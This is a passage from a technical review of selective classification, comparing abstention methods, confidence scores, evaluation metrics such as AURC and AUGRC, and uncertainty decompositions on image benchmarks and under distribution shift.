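The first term is a soft version of selective risk, which the network can lower by giving small k to the inputs it gets wrong. The second penalizes coverage below the target. The auxiliary head has an ordinary classification loss over all inputs. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that this loss keeps the shared layers from overfitting to the confident inputs. Each target coverage requires training a new network.

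Deep Gamblers treats classification as a bet. The network divides one unit of money among the labels and a reserve, which acts as an extra "abstain" class. If s_y is the bet on the true label and s_0 is the reserve, the loss is −log(s_y + s_0/o), where o is a number set by the user. With two classes and o = 1.5, if the more probable label has a probability p of at least 0.67, the reserve that minimizes the expected loss is 3(1 − p), or 0.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.6 at p = 0.8. For less certain inputs, it is 1. A network that minimizes the expected loss therefore ranks the more certain inputs exactly as Chow's rule does, so any advantage over softmax response has to come from how the network learns.

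Self-adaptive training also has an "abstain" class, but changes the training targets. It starts with the original targets, which Rabanser notes lets the network learn the ordinary task first. After that, each target becomes a running average of its old value and the network's current prediction. Suppose the old value has a weight of 0.9 and the network keeps giving an image's recorded label a probability of 0.2. After ten updates, the target for that label has dropped from 1 to 0.48. The remaining 0.52 becomes the weight on "abstain" in the loss, so the network learns to reject images whose labels it cannot fit.

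Other methods learn a score for a classifier that is already trained. ConfidNet adds a second network that predicts the probability the classifier gave to the true label. This target is appealing because it is low for confident mistakes. But if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the average target at an input is Σp². Ranking by Σp² is the same as ranking by the Brier total, which can put an input the classifier is more likely to get wrong ahead of one it is less likely to get wrong.

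Two methods from Franc and colleagues, REG and SELE, train the classifier on half the data and a selector on the other half. REG trains the selector to predict the classifier's loss, while SELE trains it to minimize a smooth substitute for the area under the risk-coverage curve. A deep ensemble doesn't need a trained selector, because softmax response can use its averaged probabilities.

### Better selection or a better classifier

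*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reports lower error rates on CIFAR-10 than competing methods, whose figures it takes from their original papers. The last three columns below convert the reported rates into approximate counts for the 10,000 test images.

| Method | Error at 100% coverage | Error at 90% coverage | Errors at 100% | Errors accepted at 90% | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
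| Self-adaptive training | 6.05% | 1.93% | 605 | 174 | 431 |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 2.19% | 612 | 197 | 415 |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 2.43% | 679 | 219 | 460 |
| Softmax response | 6.79% | 2.89% | 679 | 260 | 419 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.79% | 2.92% | 679 | 263 | 416 |

At 90% coverage, self-adaptive training accepted 86 fewer errors than softmax response. Its classifier made 74 fewer errors before any rejection, and its thousand rejections removed only 12 more errors than softmax response's did. Deep Gamblers' rejections removed slightly fewer errors than softmax response's, so by this count its whole advantage came from the classifier.

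The count may understate the selectors' contribution, because a better classifier may correct the errors that are easiest to catch and leave the selector with harder ones. Self-adaptive training caught 71% of its errors, compared with 62% for softmax response. SelectiveNet caught the most errors, but its network for 90% coverage is trained specifically for that level, so its accuracy on all images may not be the 93.21% implied by the first column.

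In 2024, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* compared 18 methods on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets. Earlier studies had compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets. On each dataset, all methods used the same network architecture, and the ensembles had ten networks. The benchmark divides each method's error rate on the inputs it accepts by the error rate of always predicting the most common class on those same inputs. The table shows this relative error, averaged over datasets, for the two best and two worst methods.

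| Data | Method | Relative error at 99% coverage | Relative error at 70% coverage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Ensemble | 0.485 | 0.365 | 25% |
| Two classes | Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 26% |
| Two classes | REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 3% |
| Two classes | Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | 8% |
| More classes | Ensemble | 0.182 | 0.117 | 36% |
| More classes | Softmax response | 0.197 | 0.127 | 36% |
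| More classes | SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 | 14% |
| More classes | REG | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0% |

At 99% coverage almost nothing is rejected, so differences in error mostly reflect the classifiers. With more than two classes, the ensemble's relative error was 8% lower than softmax response's at both 99% and 70% coverage, which suggests that the ensemble classified better and selected about equally well. REG and SELE started with higher errors, perhaps because their classifiers had only half the training data, but that does not explain why abstaining reduced their errors so little.

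The ensemble with softmax response ranked first at every coverage, but its lead over the rest of a top group of 8 to 14 methods was not statistically significant, which does not prove that the methods are equal. The benchmark used a single training split per dataset and resampled only the test data, so the significance test did not account for variation between training runs. Nine methods performed significantly worse than the leaders at least once, including SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and ConfidNet. Another of the nine was the same ensemble ranked by entropy, which compares the scores more directly because the networks were identical.

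The average error rate also doesn't show which inputs a method rejects. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the inputs, 11 of the 18 methods more than halved that class's share among accepted inputs at 70% coverage. With such a method, if 10% of patients were ill, fewer than 5% of the accepted patients would be. Chow's rule can also reduce the share this much under 0/1 loss if the rarer class is harder to recognize, so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean that a method ranks inputs poorly. Two methods designed to protect the ranking of the classes kept the share almost constant.

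The benchmark also used each score with SGR, the algorithm that searches for a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always predicting the most common class. The ensemble's error averaged about a third of this target. REG's error averaged almost three times the target, perhaps because SGR sometimes returned a threshold that had not passed its test.

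### Measures that disagree

The choice of measure can change which method ranks best. Besides AURC, researchers use excess AURC, the average gap to a perfect ordering, and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a fourth measure, AUGRC. At each coverage it takes the share of all inputs that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, then averages these shares. If a is the accuracy at full coverage,

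AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

This is half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn predictions is wrong. Lower is better, as with AURC.

The next table compares four invented classifiers on ten inputs, ranked from most to least confident.

| Classifier | Ranks of its errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 90% | 0.67 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
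| B | 8, 9, 10 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.045 |
| C | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.115 |
| D | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.256 | 0.143 | 0.170 |

A has a lower AURC than B because it makes fewer errors, even though only B's ranking is perfect. A paper that reported only AURC could present A's confidence score as the better one. A also has the lower AUGRC, so that metric does not isolate the quality of the ranking either.

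C is more accurate than D and has a higher AUROC, but D has a lower, and so better, AURC and excess AURC. This is because C's most confident prediction is wrong, which makes its selective risk 100% at 10% coverage and 50% at 20% coverage. D has a lower selective risk than C only up to 30% coverage. At 80% coverage, C's selective risk is 12.5% and D's is 50%, so C is the better choice for a hospital that wants predictions on 80% of its scans.

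Traub and colleagues regard this reversal as a flaw in AURC, but AURC is the right average when the target coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. AUGRC is closer to Chow's problem, in which each abstention adds a fixed loss. Two classifiers with the same coverage have the same total loss from abstaining, so the difference in their total losses is the difference in the share of inputs they accept and get wrong. AUGRC averages that share over coverages. Someone who already knows the coverage or the loss per abstention can compare the classifiers at that value without using either average.

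The reversal also happens with real networks. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than Monte Carlo dropout with an entropy score, but a worse AURC because of a few confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

### Medical images and the limits of AUROC

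*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. It compared the scores by AUROC to keep accuracy from affecting the comparison. The datasets ranged from 780 images to tens of thousands. The colon images for training and testing came from different clinical centres. Every network used the same dropout during training, because an earlier practice of training the softmax baseline without dropout could make a rival score look better than it was.

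No score consistently beat softmax response. Ensembles of three networks raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1% on the CT slices and from 66.3% to 68.2% on the kidney cells, but did not consistently improve AUROC. Tests on two other architectures gave the same result, though they covered only the scores that took little enough compute to rerun. AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so softmax response and the other scores did detect errors. But on most datasets, a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct predictions also accepted a large share of the wrong ones.

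When the classifiers differ, AUROC partly reflects their accuracy as well as the quality of selection. Suppose a single network makes 100 errors, 60 with low confidence and 40 with high confidence. An ensemble that corrects 50 of the low-confidence errors still makes the other 10 and all 40 high-confidence errors. Its AUROC may then be lower than the single network's, even if it assigns each remaining error the same confidence as the single network did. The medical results therefore do not rule out that an ensemble's confidence is better than a single network's. A cleaner test would use the ensemble's confidence to rank the single network's predictions.

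Some of the other scores, including ConfidNet, TrustScore and DOCTOR, leave the classifier unchanged and so avoid this problem. TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. DOCTOR is a function of Σp², so it ranks images by the Brier total. These scores did not consistently beat softmax response, which is stronger evidence that softmax response is hard to improve on. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax response on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal features separated the classes less well.

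A 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg calls deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty estimation, but it rates methods on calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Neither measures how well a score ranks errors on familiar data.

A score can also use information from outside the classifier. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) added a separate image-and-text model to existing vision-language models to score how well a proposed label or caption matches the image, with help from similar examples in a reference dataset. The method had a better AURC than competing methods on captioning, image-text matching and fine-grained classification. The underlying predictions stay the same, so the gain comes from selection. For a fixed set of classes, the highest class probability must be right for each input to be the optimal score, as the sharp and blurred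 scans showed. Sarkar and colleagues state that calibration is enough, but that is a weaker condition.

### Is a better ranking possible?

These experiments can show which of several scores ranks errors best on a given dataset, but not how close that score comes to the best possible ranking, because the true probability of error at each input is unknown. Softmax response may be hard to outperform because it is nearly optimal, or because the alternatives are trained on the same data and miss the same errors.

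Some errors can't be predicted from the input, so even the best possible confidence score may fall short of a perfect ordering. Rabanser and Papernot used additional human labels for CIFAR images to identify those that people labeled differently. Selective accuracy was lower on images with more disagreement, which suggests that part of the gap comes from label noise that no confidence score could remove.

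Simulated data can be used to check whether a method abstains on the undecidable cases, as well as how often it errs. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) simulated videos of pairs of tiny membrane bubbles that are either joined by a thin neck or separate. The simulator marks the videos in which the evidence is too weak to decide, but does not give the true probability of each answer. Their method learns one model of how joined pairs move and another of how separate pairs move, and abstains when both predict the next frames about equally well.

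Over ten simulated datasets, the method's selective risk at 80% coverage was 3.80%, compared with 3.82% for a deep ensemble. The share of abstentions that fell on ambiguous videos was 4 percentage points higher for the method than for the ensemble. Jhawar and colleagues then trained selectors for both kinds of model using labels that marked the ambiguous videos. The difference in this share grew to 28 points, while the selective risks remained almost equal.

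## Experiments comparing total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An experiment can score a reject rule by its loss or regret on the accepted inputs. Ordinary labels are enough to measure loss, but measuring regret requires the true label probabilities. These are known exactly only in simulations, though images that many people have labelled can be used to approximate them.

### A simulation scored by regret

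In each of 3,000 trials, Franc and Paplham drew a cubic curve at random, with a prior variance of 1 for the intercept and 0.1 for each of the other three coefficients. The inputs came from a standard normal distribution, and the noise was the same as in their straight-line example. They compared a threshold on epistemic uncertainty, a threshold on total uncertainty and the plug-in rule, which here amounts to a threshold on the noise variance alone. They measured each rule by the area under its curve of regret against coverage.

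The epistemic rule performed best at every training set size. The total rule did almost as well on small samples but behaved like the plug-in rule on large ones. The variances at three inputs, calculated from the set-up, explain these results.

| Input x | Noise variance | Epistemic variance before training | Total before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.54 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| 0 | 2.66 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
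| 2 | 4.10 | 9.4 | 13.5 |

With little data, both rules accept inputs near 0 first and reject those at the two ends. With a thousand training points, the epistemic variance between −2 and 2 is at most a few hundredths, so the total variance nearly equals the noise variance. The total rule therefore accepts inputs at −2 before those at 0, while the epistemic rule still accepts those at 0 first.

If Franc and Paplham had scored the rules by squared error instead of regret, the rule based on total uncertainty would have performed best.

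### Matching the score to the loss

In theory, total uncertainty should also come from the same loss that scores the predictions. Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts the type of forest on a patch of land from map data. They ranked 10,000 test cases by each uncertainty score, then measured the average loss on the remaining cases as they removed the least certain ones. The table gives the area under each resulting curve for 0/1 loss, averaged over three runs, with lower values being better.

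| Loss that defines the score | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |
| Brier loss | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| 0/1 loss | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |

Total uncertainty performed best for every loss, and the 0/1-loss version performed best for every type of uncertainty. The choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice between total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty under 0/1 loss (0.225) did better than total uncertainty measured by entropy (0.234), so comparing only those two would make total uncertainty look like the worse score.

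Matching the total uncertainty measure to the loss used for scoring made a clear difference only for 0/1 loss. Under log loss, the log and Brier totals had areas of 0.916 and 0.915, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Under Brier loss, the 0/1 total was slightly better than the matching Brier total, with an area of 0.356 against 0.358.

This is a weak test of epistemic uncertainty. The forest had 20 trees with at most five levels each and was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, so many of its errors probably came from the trees being too shallow and few from a lack of data. Because all the trees share that limit, their disagreement cannot reveal it. However, Hofman and colleagues reported the same pattern on a dataset of poker hands, where the trees could have up to 20 levels.

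### Images with repeated labels

Paplhám and colleagues ran the largest comparison, evaluating fourteen methods on images with repeated human labels. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If 45 out of 50 people label an image "cat", the estimated probability of "cat" is 0.9. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 has a log-loss regret of 0.29 on this image. Its regret under 0/1 loss is zero, because it still picks the most common label.

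The votes are an imperfect substitute for the true probabilities. With fifty votes, a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The votes also measure how people perceive a small, blurry photograph, although the animal in it was definitely either a cat or a dog. A network that correctly identified the animal with certainty would still receive a large regret if people had split 60–40.

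Every method supplied predicted probabilities and separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Besides Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, the fourteen included these three:

- A last-layer Laplace approximation gives the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution, as Kristiadi and colleagues did.
- SWAG continues training, collects snapshots of the weights and samples networks from a distribution fitted to them.
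- An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass.

The methods differ in accuracy, so the comparison uses a normalized area. It is 0 if a score ranks the images as well as the true loss or regret would, and 1 if it does no better than random order. The next table gives this area for five of the methods on CIFAR-10H, averaged over three training runs. The first three numeric columns use the 0/1 versions of the scores to rank images by probability of error. The last three use the log-loss versions to rank them by regret.

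| Method | Error: epistemic | Error: aleatoric | Error: total | Regret: epistemic | Regret: aleatoric | Regret: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.275 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Dropout (rate 0.1) | 0.922 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.981 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| SWAG | 0.291 | 0.203 | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
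| Evidential | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.153 |

The epistemic score of the Laplace approximation was almost useless for predicting errors. Networks that differ only in their last layer probably choose the same label for nearly every image. The 0/1 epistemic score is then zero for most images, so they are tied and accepted in random order. The total score avoids these ties because it also depends on how confident the networks are.

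The regret columns are more surprising. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to estimate regret, yet total uncertainty ranked images by regret at least as well in 83 of the 84 comparisons across fourteen methods, three losses and two tasks. The difference in the one exception was small (0.193 against 0.186). So on this dataset, even a user who wanted low regret would have done better with total uncertainty. This doesn't contradict the theorem that favours the epistemic rule, because the theorem assumes a learner with a correct posterior, and these networks evidently have poor ones.

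The same results give little reason to prefer the total estimate to the aleatoric one, because adding the epistemic part usually made little difference. Under log loss, the two estimates scored within 0.002 of each other on the corresponding error-ranking test for twelve of the fourteen methods.

A method can have a low normalized area and still perform poorly. The evidential network was the best of the fourteen methods at ranking its own losses, but its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 95.9% for the deep ensemble, and its regret without normalization was the highest. It was also the best at ranking regret under log loss but thirteenth under Brier loss, so a claim that one method "estimates epistemic uncertainty best" means little unless it specifies the loss.

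### Why loss and regret usually rank the methods alike

Paplhám and colleagues also ranked the methods by loss and by regret, using each method's epistemic estimate as the score. On CIFAR-10H, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 under log loss. On Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree images, the correlation was only 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with fifteen methods. On that dataset, BatchEnsemble, a variant of the deep ensemble that uses less computation, came first for regret and seventh for loss, while PostNet came first for loss and eleventh for regret.

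Most of the difference comes from the training labels. The CIFAR-10H networks were trained on one label per image, while the Treeversity#6 networks in this comparison were trained on the annotators' votes. If people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on an image, a network trained on votes may also predict 50–50. Its expected log loss is then 0.69, all of it aleatoric, and its regret is zero. A network trained on single labels may instead give "cat" a probability of 0.99, which makes its expected loss 2.31, of which 1.61 is regret. For a network trained on single labels, ambiguous images also have high regret, so ranking images by loss or by regret gives nearly the same order.

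The next table compares the two kinds of training. The third column gives regret as a share of the loss. The fourth column gives the rank correlation between loss and regret across the images, and the last gives the correlation between the two rankings of methods.

| Dataset | Training labels | Regret share | Correlation over images | Correlation of method rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | one per image | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
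| Treeversity#6 | one per image | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Treeversity#6 | votes | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Treeversity#1 | votes | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Pig | one per image | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Pig | votes | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

On Treeversity#6, switching from single labels to votes separated the two tasks completely. On the Pig dataset, the same switch also weakened the correlation over images, but the rankings of methods became more similar. This may be due to chance, since training runs on Pig agreed only moderately on the regret ranking (0.56 to 0.67). One other dataset, QualityMRI, showed a negative correlation between the rankings by loss and by regret, but two runs of the same regret test on it had a correlation of just 0.02, so this result is not usable evidence. The evidence that loss and regret can favour different methods in practice therefore comes mainly from Treeversity#6.

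Rankings of methods by loss and by regret can agree even when ambiguous images don't tend to have high regret. On APPA-REAL, a dataset of faces with many people's guesses of each person's age, the aleatoric part of the loss and the regret had a rank correlation of only about 0.1, but the two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.92. Regret is part of the loss, so if it varies enough between images, it also affects their order by loss.

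These results suggest that for classifiers trained on one label per image, as almost all are, the choice between low loss and low regret would rarely change which method looks best under log loss. Under Brier loss, the correlation on CIFAR-10H was lower, at 0.64.

### What weighting the two estimates gains

If a user limits both loss and regret, the best rule thresholds a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A method that estimates the two separately and well should therefore beat any single score. To test this, Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible combinations of coverage, loss and regret. They call this shortfall the Pareto gap and scale it so that 0 is optimal and 1 is random order. Each method could use whatever weights, including negative ones, gave the best results on the test images.

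On CIFAR-10H, the median gap was 0.27. The gap was about 6% smaller when weighting the two estimates than when using the method's best single score. This difference is almost no evidence of the quality of the estimates, because the true loss and the true regret order these images almost identically. One score would be nearly enough even if both estimates were perfect.

Pig and Treeversity#6 are better tests because the two orders differ there. On Pig, weighting reduced the gap by a median of 4%, to 0.40. On Treeversity#6, the median reduction was 9%, from roughly 0.31 to 0.28, whereas perfect estimates would have reduced the gap to zero. BatchEnsemble had the largest reduction, at 22%. A real user would probably gain less, because they would have to choose the weights on other data.

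Separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could therefore have helped, but current methods captured very little of the possible gain. This is a reason not to build a reject rule on today's separate estimates, though better estimates might still be useful.

### The dispute over correlated estimates

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had earlier evaluated nineteen methods on one set of trained models. Most of the methods predicted errors about as well as the baseline, and different methods did best on different tasks. On standard benchmarks, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.78. Mucsányi and colleagues took this as evidence that the two estimates capture the same thing and that the methods had failed to separate them.

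Paplhám and colleagues used the repeated labels in CIFAR-10H to check their objection that the true aleatoric and epistemic parts may be correlated too. Under log loss, the true aleatoric part and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87. The next table compares this correlation with that of four methods' estimates and repeats how well each epistemic estimate ranked the images by regret.

| Source of the two parts | Correlation between the parts | Normalized area for regret |
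|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.87 | 0 |
| Evidential | 0.999 | 0.153 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.92 | 0.476 |
| Dropout (rate 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.540 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.77 | 0.478 |

The deep ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates were less correlated with each other than the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties were, so rejecting estimates because they are highly correlated would mean rejecting the true values before the ensemble's. Matching the true correlation doesn't show that a method works either. Dropout came close to it, but the ranking from its epistemic estimate was closer to random than to the correct ranking. The evidential network's two estimates were nearly identical, yet they ranked regret best.

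The correlation depends on how the network was trained and on the loss, as well as on the data. Training on votes lowered the true correlation from 0.65 to 0.37 on MiceBone, a microscopy dataset, and from 0.44 to 0.15 on Treeversity#6. On CIFAR-10H, it was 0.87 under log loss but 0.22 under 0/1 loss. Part of the 0.87 is presumably due to networks being overconfident on ambiguous images, as in the cat-and-dog example.

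Mucsányi and colleagues may well have been right that the methods fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The small gains from weighting on Pig and Treeversity#6 also suggest this, as do the poor epistemic rankings that Wizgall and colleagues found in regression. But the correlation is not good evidence for it. A fair test needs a dataset on which true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rank the inputs differently, and very few exist.

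### Choosing which cases to label

When deferred cases come back with labels, epistemic scores have also been proposed for selecting the cases that would improve the model most. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Each network started with 1,000 labelled images, and each of nine rounds added labels for the 1,000 images with the highest scores. Under log loss, the epistemic estimate gave the highest average accuracy for only three of thirteen methods, the total for another three and the aleatoric estimate for seven. The choice of component often made little difference. For the deep ensemble, average accuracy was 83.1% with the epistemic estimate, 82.6% with the total and 82.3% with the aleatoric estimate.

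Poor estimates are only part of the explanation. Paplhám and colleagues used seven datasets with annotator votes, which let them choose training images by true regret. Choosing by an ordinary score from the same network, such as its entropy, led to higher accuracy than choosing by true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. When each new image came with a single label, choosing by true regret was worse than choosing at random in every run on six of the seven datasets. A plausible reason is that the highest-regret images were often ambiguous, and training on a single label for an ambiguous image makes a network overconfident.

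In the age-estimation task, by contrast, choosing by true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods when the new images came with votes, although for ten of them the method's own epistemic or total score did even better. High regret at an input can therefore indicate where labels would help, but not reliably.

### Disagreement within and between language models

Language models seldom provide usable probabilities for whole answers, so researchers sample several answers and measure how much they agree, a method called self-consistency. This method can fail because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) added a second term, the disagreement across five models, and called the sum total uncertainty. Total uncertainty was a better guide to when to abstain than self-consistency alone.

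In a hypothetical example, five models are asked for the capital of Australia. One answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, and the other four answer "Canberra". The first model's self-consistency shows no uncertainty about "Sydney", but comparing the models shows a great deal. If all five had learned the same mistake, the comparison would not reveal it either.

The result resembles the finding that total uncertainty beats its parts, but the parts are defined differently here. Hamidieh and colleagues call the variation within one model aleatoric. In the sense used for coins and scans, the question about Australia has no aleatoric uncertainty, because it has only one right answer. If a model alternated between "Sydney" and "Canberra", all of its expected loss would be epistemic in that sense, but Hamidieh and colleagues would call the variation aleatoric. Answers can also vary a lot without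 any being wrong, as when a model asked to name any river in France answers "Loire", "Seine" and "Rhône" in turn.

The experiment therefore supports consulting several models, each of which may have information the others lack. It does not test whether a reject rule should treat label noise differently from a lack of knowledge. It also compares samples from one model with the output of five, so some of the five models' advantage may come from the extra computation and knowledge.

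## Experiments on abstention under distribution shift

When the data change, a selective classifier can fail in three ways. It may make more errors, its confidence may rank right and wrong predictions less well, or the threshold chosen on the old data may give a different coverage and selective risk. Extra errors and a worse ranking both raise the risk-coverage curve, so you can't tell them apart from the curve alone. A misplaced threshold doesn't affect the curve, because the curve includes every threshold. Suppose a new scanner moves every confidence in the earlier table of ten scans a third of the way towards 1. The ranking and the curve stay the same, but the confidence of the wrong prediction on scan 5 rises from 0.86 to 0.91, so the classifier now accepts it at a threshold of 0.90. Coverage rises from 40% to 50%, and selective risk from 0 to 20%.

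Each failure needs its own test. Accuracy at full coverage measures the extra errors. AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score ranks errors above correct predictions, but a shift also changes which errors there are. Comparing several scores on the same predictions avoids that problem. To test a threshold, experimenters have to set it on data from before the shift and report coverage and selective risk on the shifted data.

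### Softmax response under many kinds of shift

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark built from six image datasets. The paper compared softmax response with scores from several research fields, including ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. None of the other scores beat softmax response across the range of corrupted images and unfamiliar versions of known classes. The table gives softmax response results for small convolutional networks before and after four shifts.

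| Data and shift | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 94.3% → 72.8% | 0.937 → 0.865 | 0.006 → 0.093 |
| Photographs, new subclasses such as unseen breeds | 92.7% → 63.6% | 0.938 → 0.780 | 0.008 → 0.175 |
| Tissue images, unseen hospital | 94.0% → 73.9% | 0.892 → 0.712 | 0.010 → 0.143 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 76.2% → 73.2% | 0.891 → 0.903 | 0.062 → 0.070 |

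At the unseen hospital, the network made more errors, and its uncertainty scores were worse at ranking errors above correct predictions. At the new camera locations, accuracy fell slightly but the ranking did not get worse, so the small rise in AURC came from the extra errors.

Some competing methods did better on individual tests. ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.132 at the unseen hospital, compared with 0.143 for softmax response. But on the wildlife photographs its AURC was about twice that of softmax response, even at familiar locations.

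New classes were the main exception. In these tests, Jaeger and colleagues counted every answer on a new class as an error and left out images from known classes that the network misclassified. When they added Tiny ImageNet photographs to the test set of a CIFAR-100 network, the highest logit had an AURC of 0.270, compared with 0.321 for softmax response. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which can be lower for unfamiliar objects.

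AURC can understate differences between confidence scores. A CIFAR-10 network tested with street numbers as the new classes had an AURC of 0.429 with softmax response and 0.421 with the highest logit. Even a perfect ordering would have had an AURC of about 0.409, because three quarters of the test images belonged to new classes. AUROC shows the improvement more clearly, rising from 0.958 with softmax response to 0.976 with the highest logit.

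A detector of unfamiliar inputs can reject many that the classifier would label correctly. One such detector measures an image's distance from the training classes in the features of a vision transformer, a larger pretrained network. It beat softmax response when the new classes were digits held out of training, with an AURC of 0.124 against 0.147. On new subclasses of CIFAR-100 categories, its AUROC was only 0.576, against 0.818 for softmax response, although accuracy was 79.9% in both cases.

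### Total uncertainty and its parts under shift

The benchmark also compared total uncertainty with its two parts, using the log-loss versions of all three, estimated with dropout. These scores and softmax response use the same averaged predictions, so differences in AUROC come from the ranking alone.

| Shift | Softmax response | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.845 |
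| Tissue images, unseen hospital | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| Wildlife, new locations | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.894 |
| Wildlife, new species | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-10, street numbers as new classes | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100, street numbers as new classes | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.886 |

Epistemic uncertainty should be most useful on new classes, because the training data contain no examples of them. But it ranked first on only one of the three new-class tests in the table and last on the other two. Dropout also gave poor epistemic estimates on familiar images, so these results are stronger evidence against the dropout estimate than against using epistemic uncertainty in general. They give no reason to replace total uncertainty with a dropout-based epistemic score when the data may change.

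### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot also measured their gap to a perfect ordering under shift. On CIFAR-10C, which applies algorithmic corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity, the gap widened as the severity increased. It also widened on the same kind of tissue images from an unseen hospital.

In FD-Shifts, the average gap implied by the reported accuracy and AURC grew from about 0.008 to about 0.11 at the unseen hospital but stayed near 0.03 at the new camera locations.

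The gap can widen even if the ranking does not get worse. With AUGRC in place of AURC, the gap to a perfect ordering is (1 − AUROC)a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, so it grows as accuracy falls towards 50% even if AUROC stays the same. At the unseen hospital, the AUGRC gap grew from 0.006 to 0.056. The loss of accuracy alone would have more than tripled it, to 0.021, if AUROC had stayed at 0.892. The rest of the increase came from the worse ranking.

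Rabanser and Papernot conclude that selective classifiers become confidently wrong under shift. The curves they report cannot show overconfidence, so the calibration errors in FD-Shifts are better evidence. The calibration error of softmax response rose from 0.01 to 0.14 on data from an unseen hospital and from 0.03 to 0.16 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Jaeger and colleagues also used SGR to choose fixed thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with a target error rate of 15%. The thresholds met the target on ordinary test images but began to miss it as image corruption grew stronger.

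### Artificial corruptions and real changes

The corruptions and the unseen hospital reduced accuracy by similar amounts (21.5 and 20.1 percentage points), but AUROC fell by 0.07 on the corrupted images and by 0.18 at the hospital. The datasets and networks differ, so the type of shift may not explain the whole difference. Still, the loss of accuracy evidently doesn't determine how much the ranking worsens.

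Tests on corrupted images can also favour a method that does worse under other shifts. Jaeger and colleagues trained networks with the Deep Gamblers loss and averaged their softmax outputs over dropout runs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this approach had an AURC of 0.082, better than the 0.093 of ordinary softmax response. It was also better at the familiar hospitals, with 0.004 against 0.010, but at the unseen hospital its AURC was 0.273, almost twice the 0.143 of ordinary softmax response.

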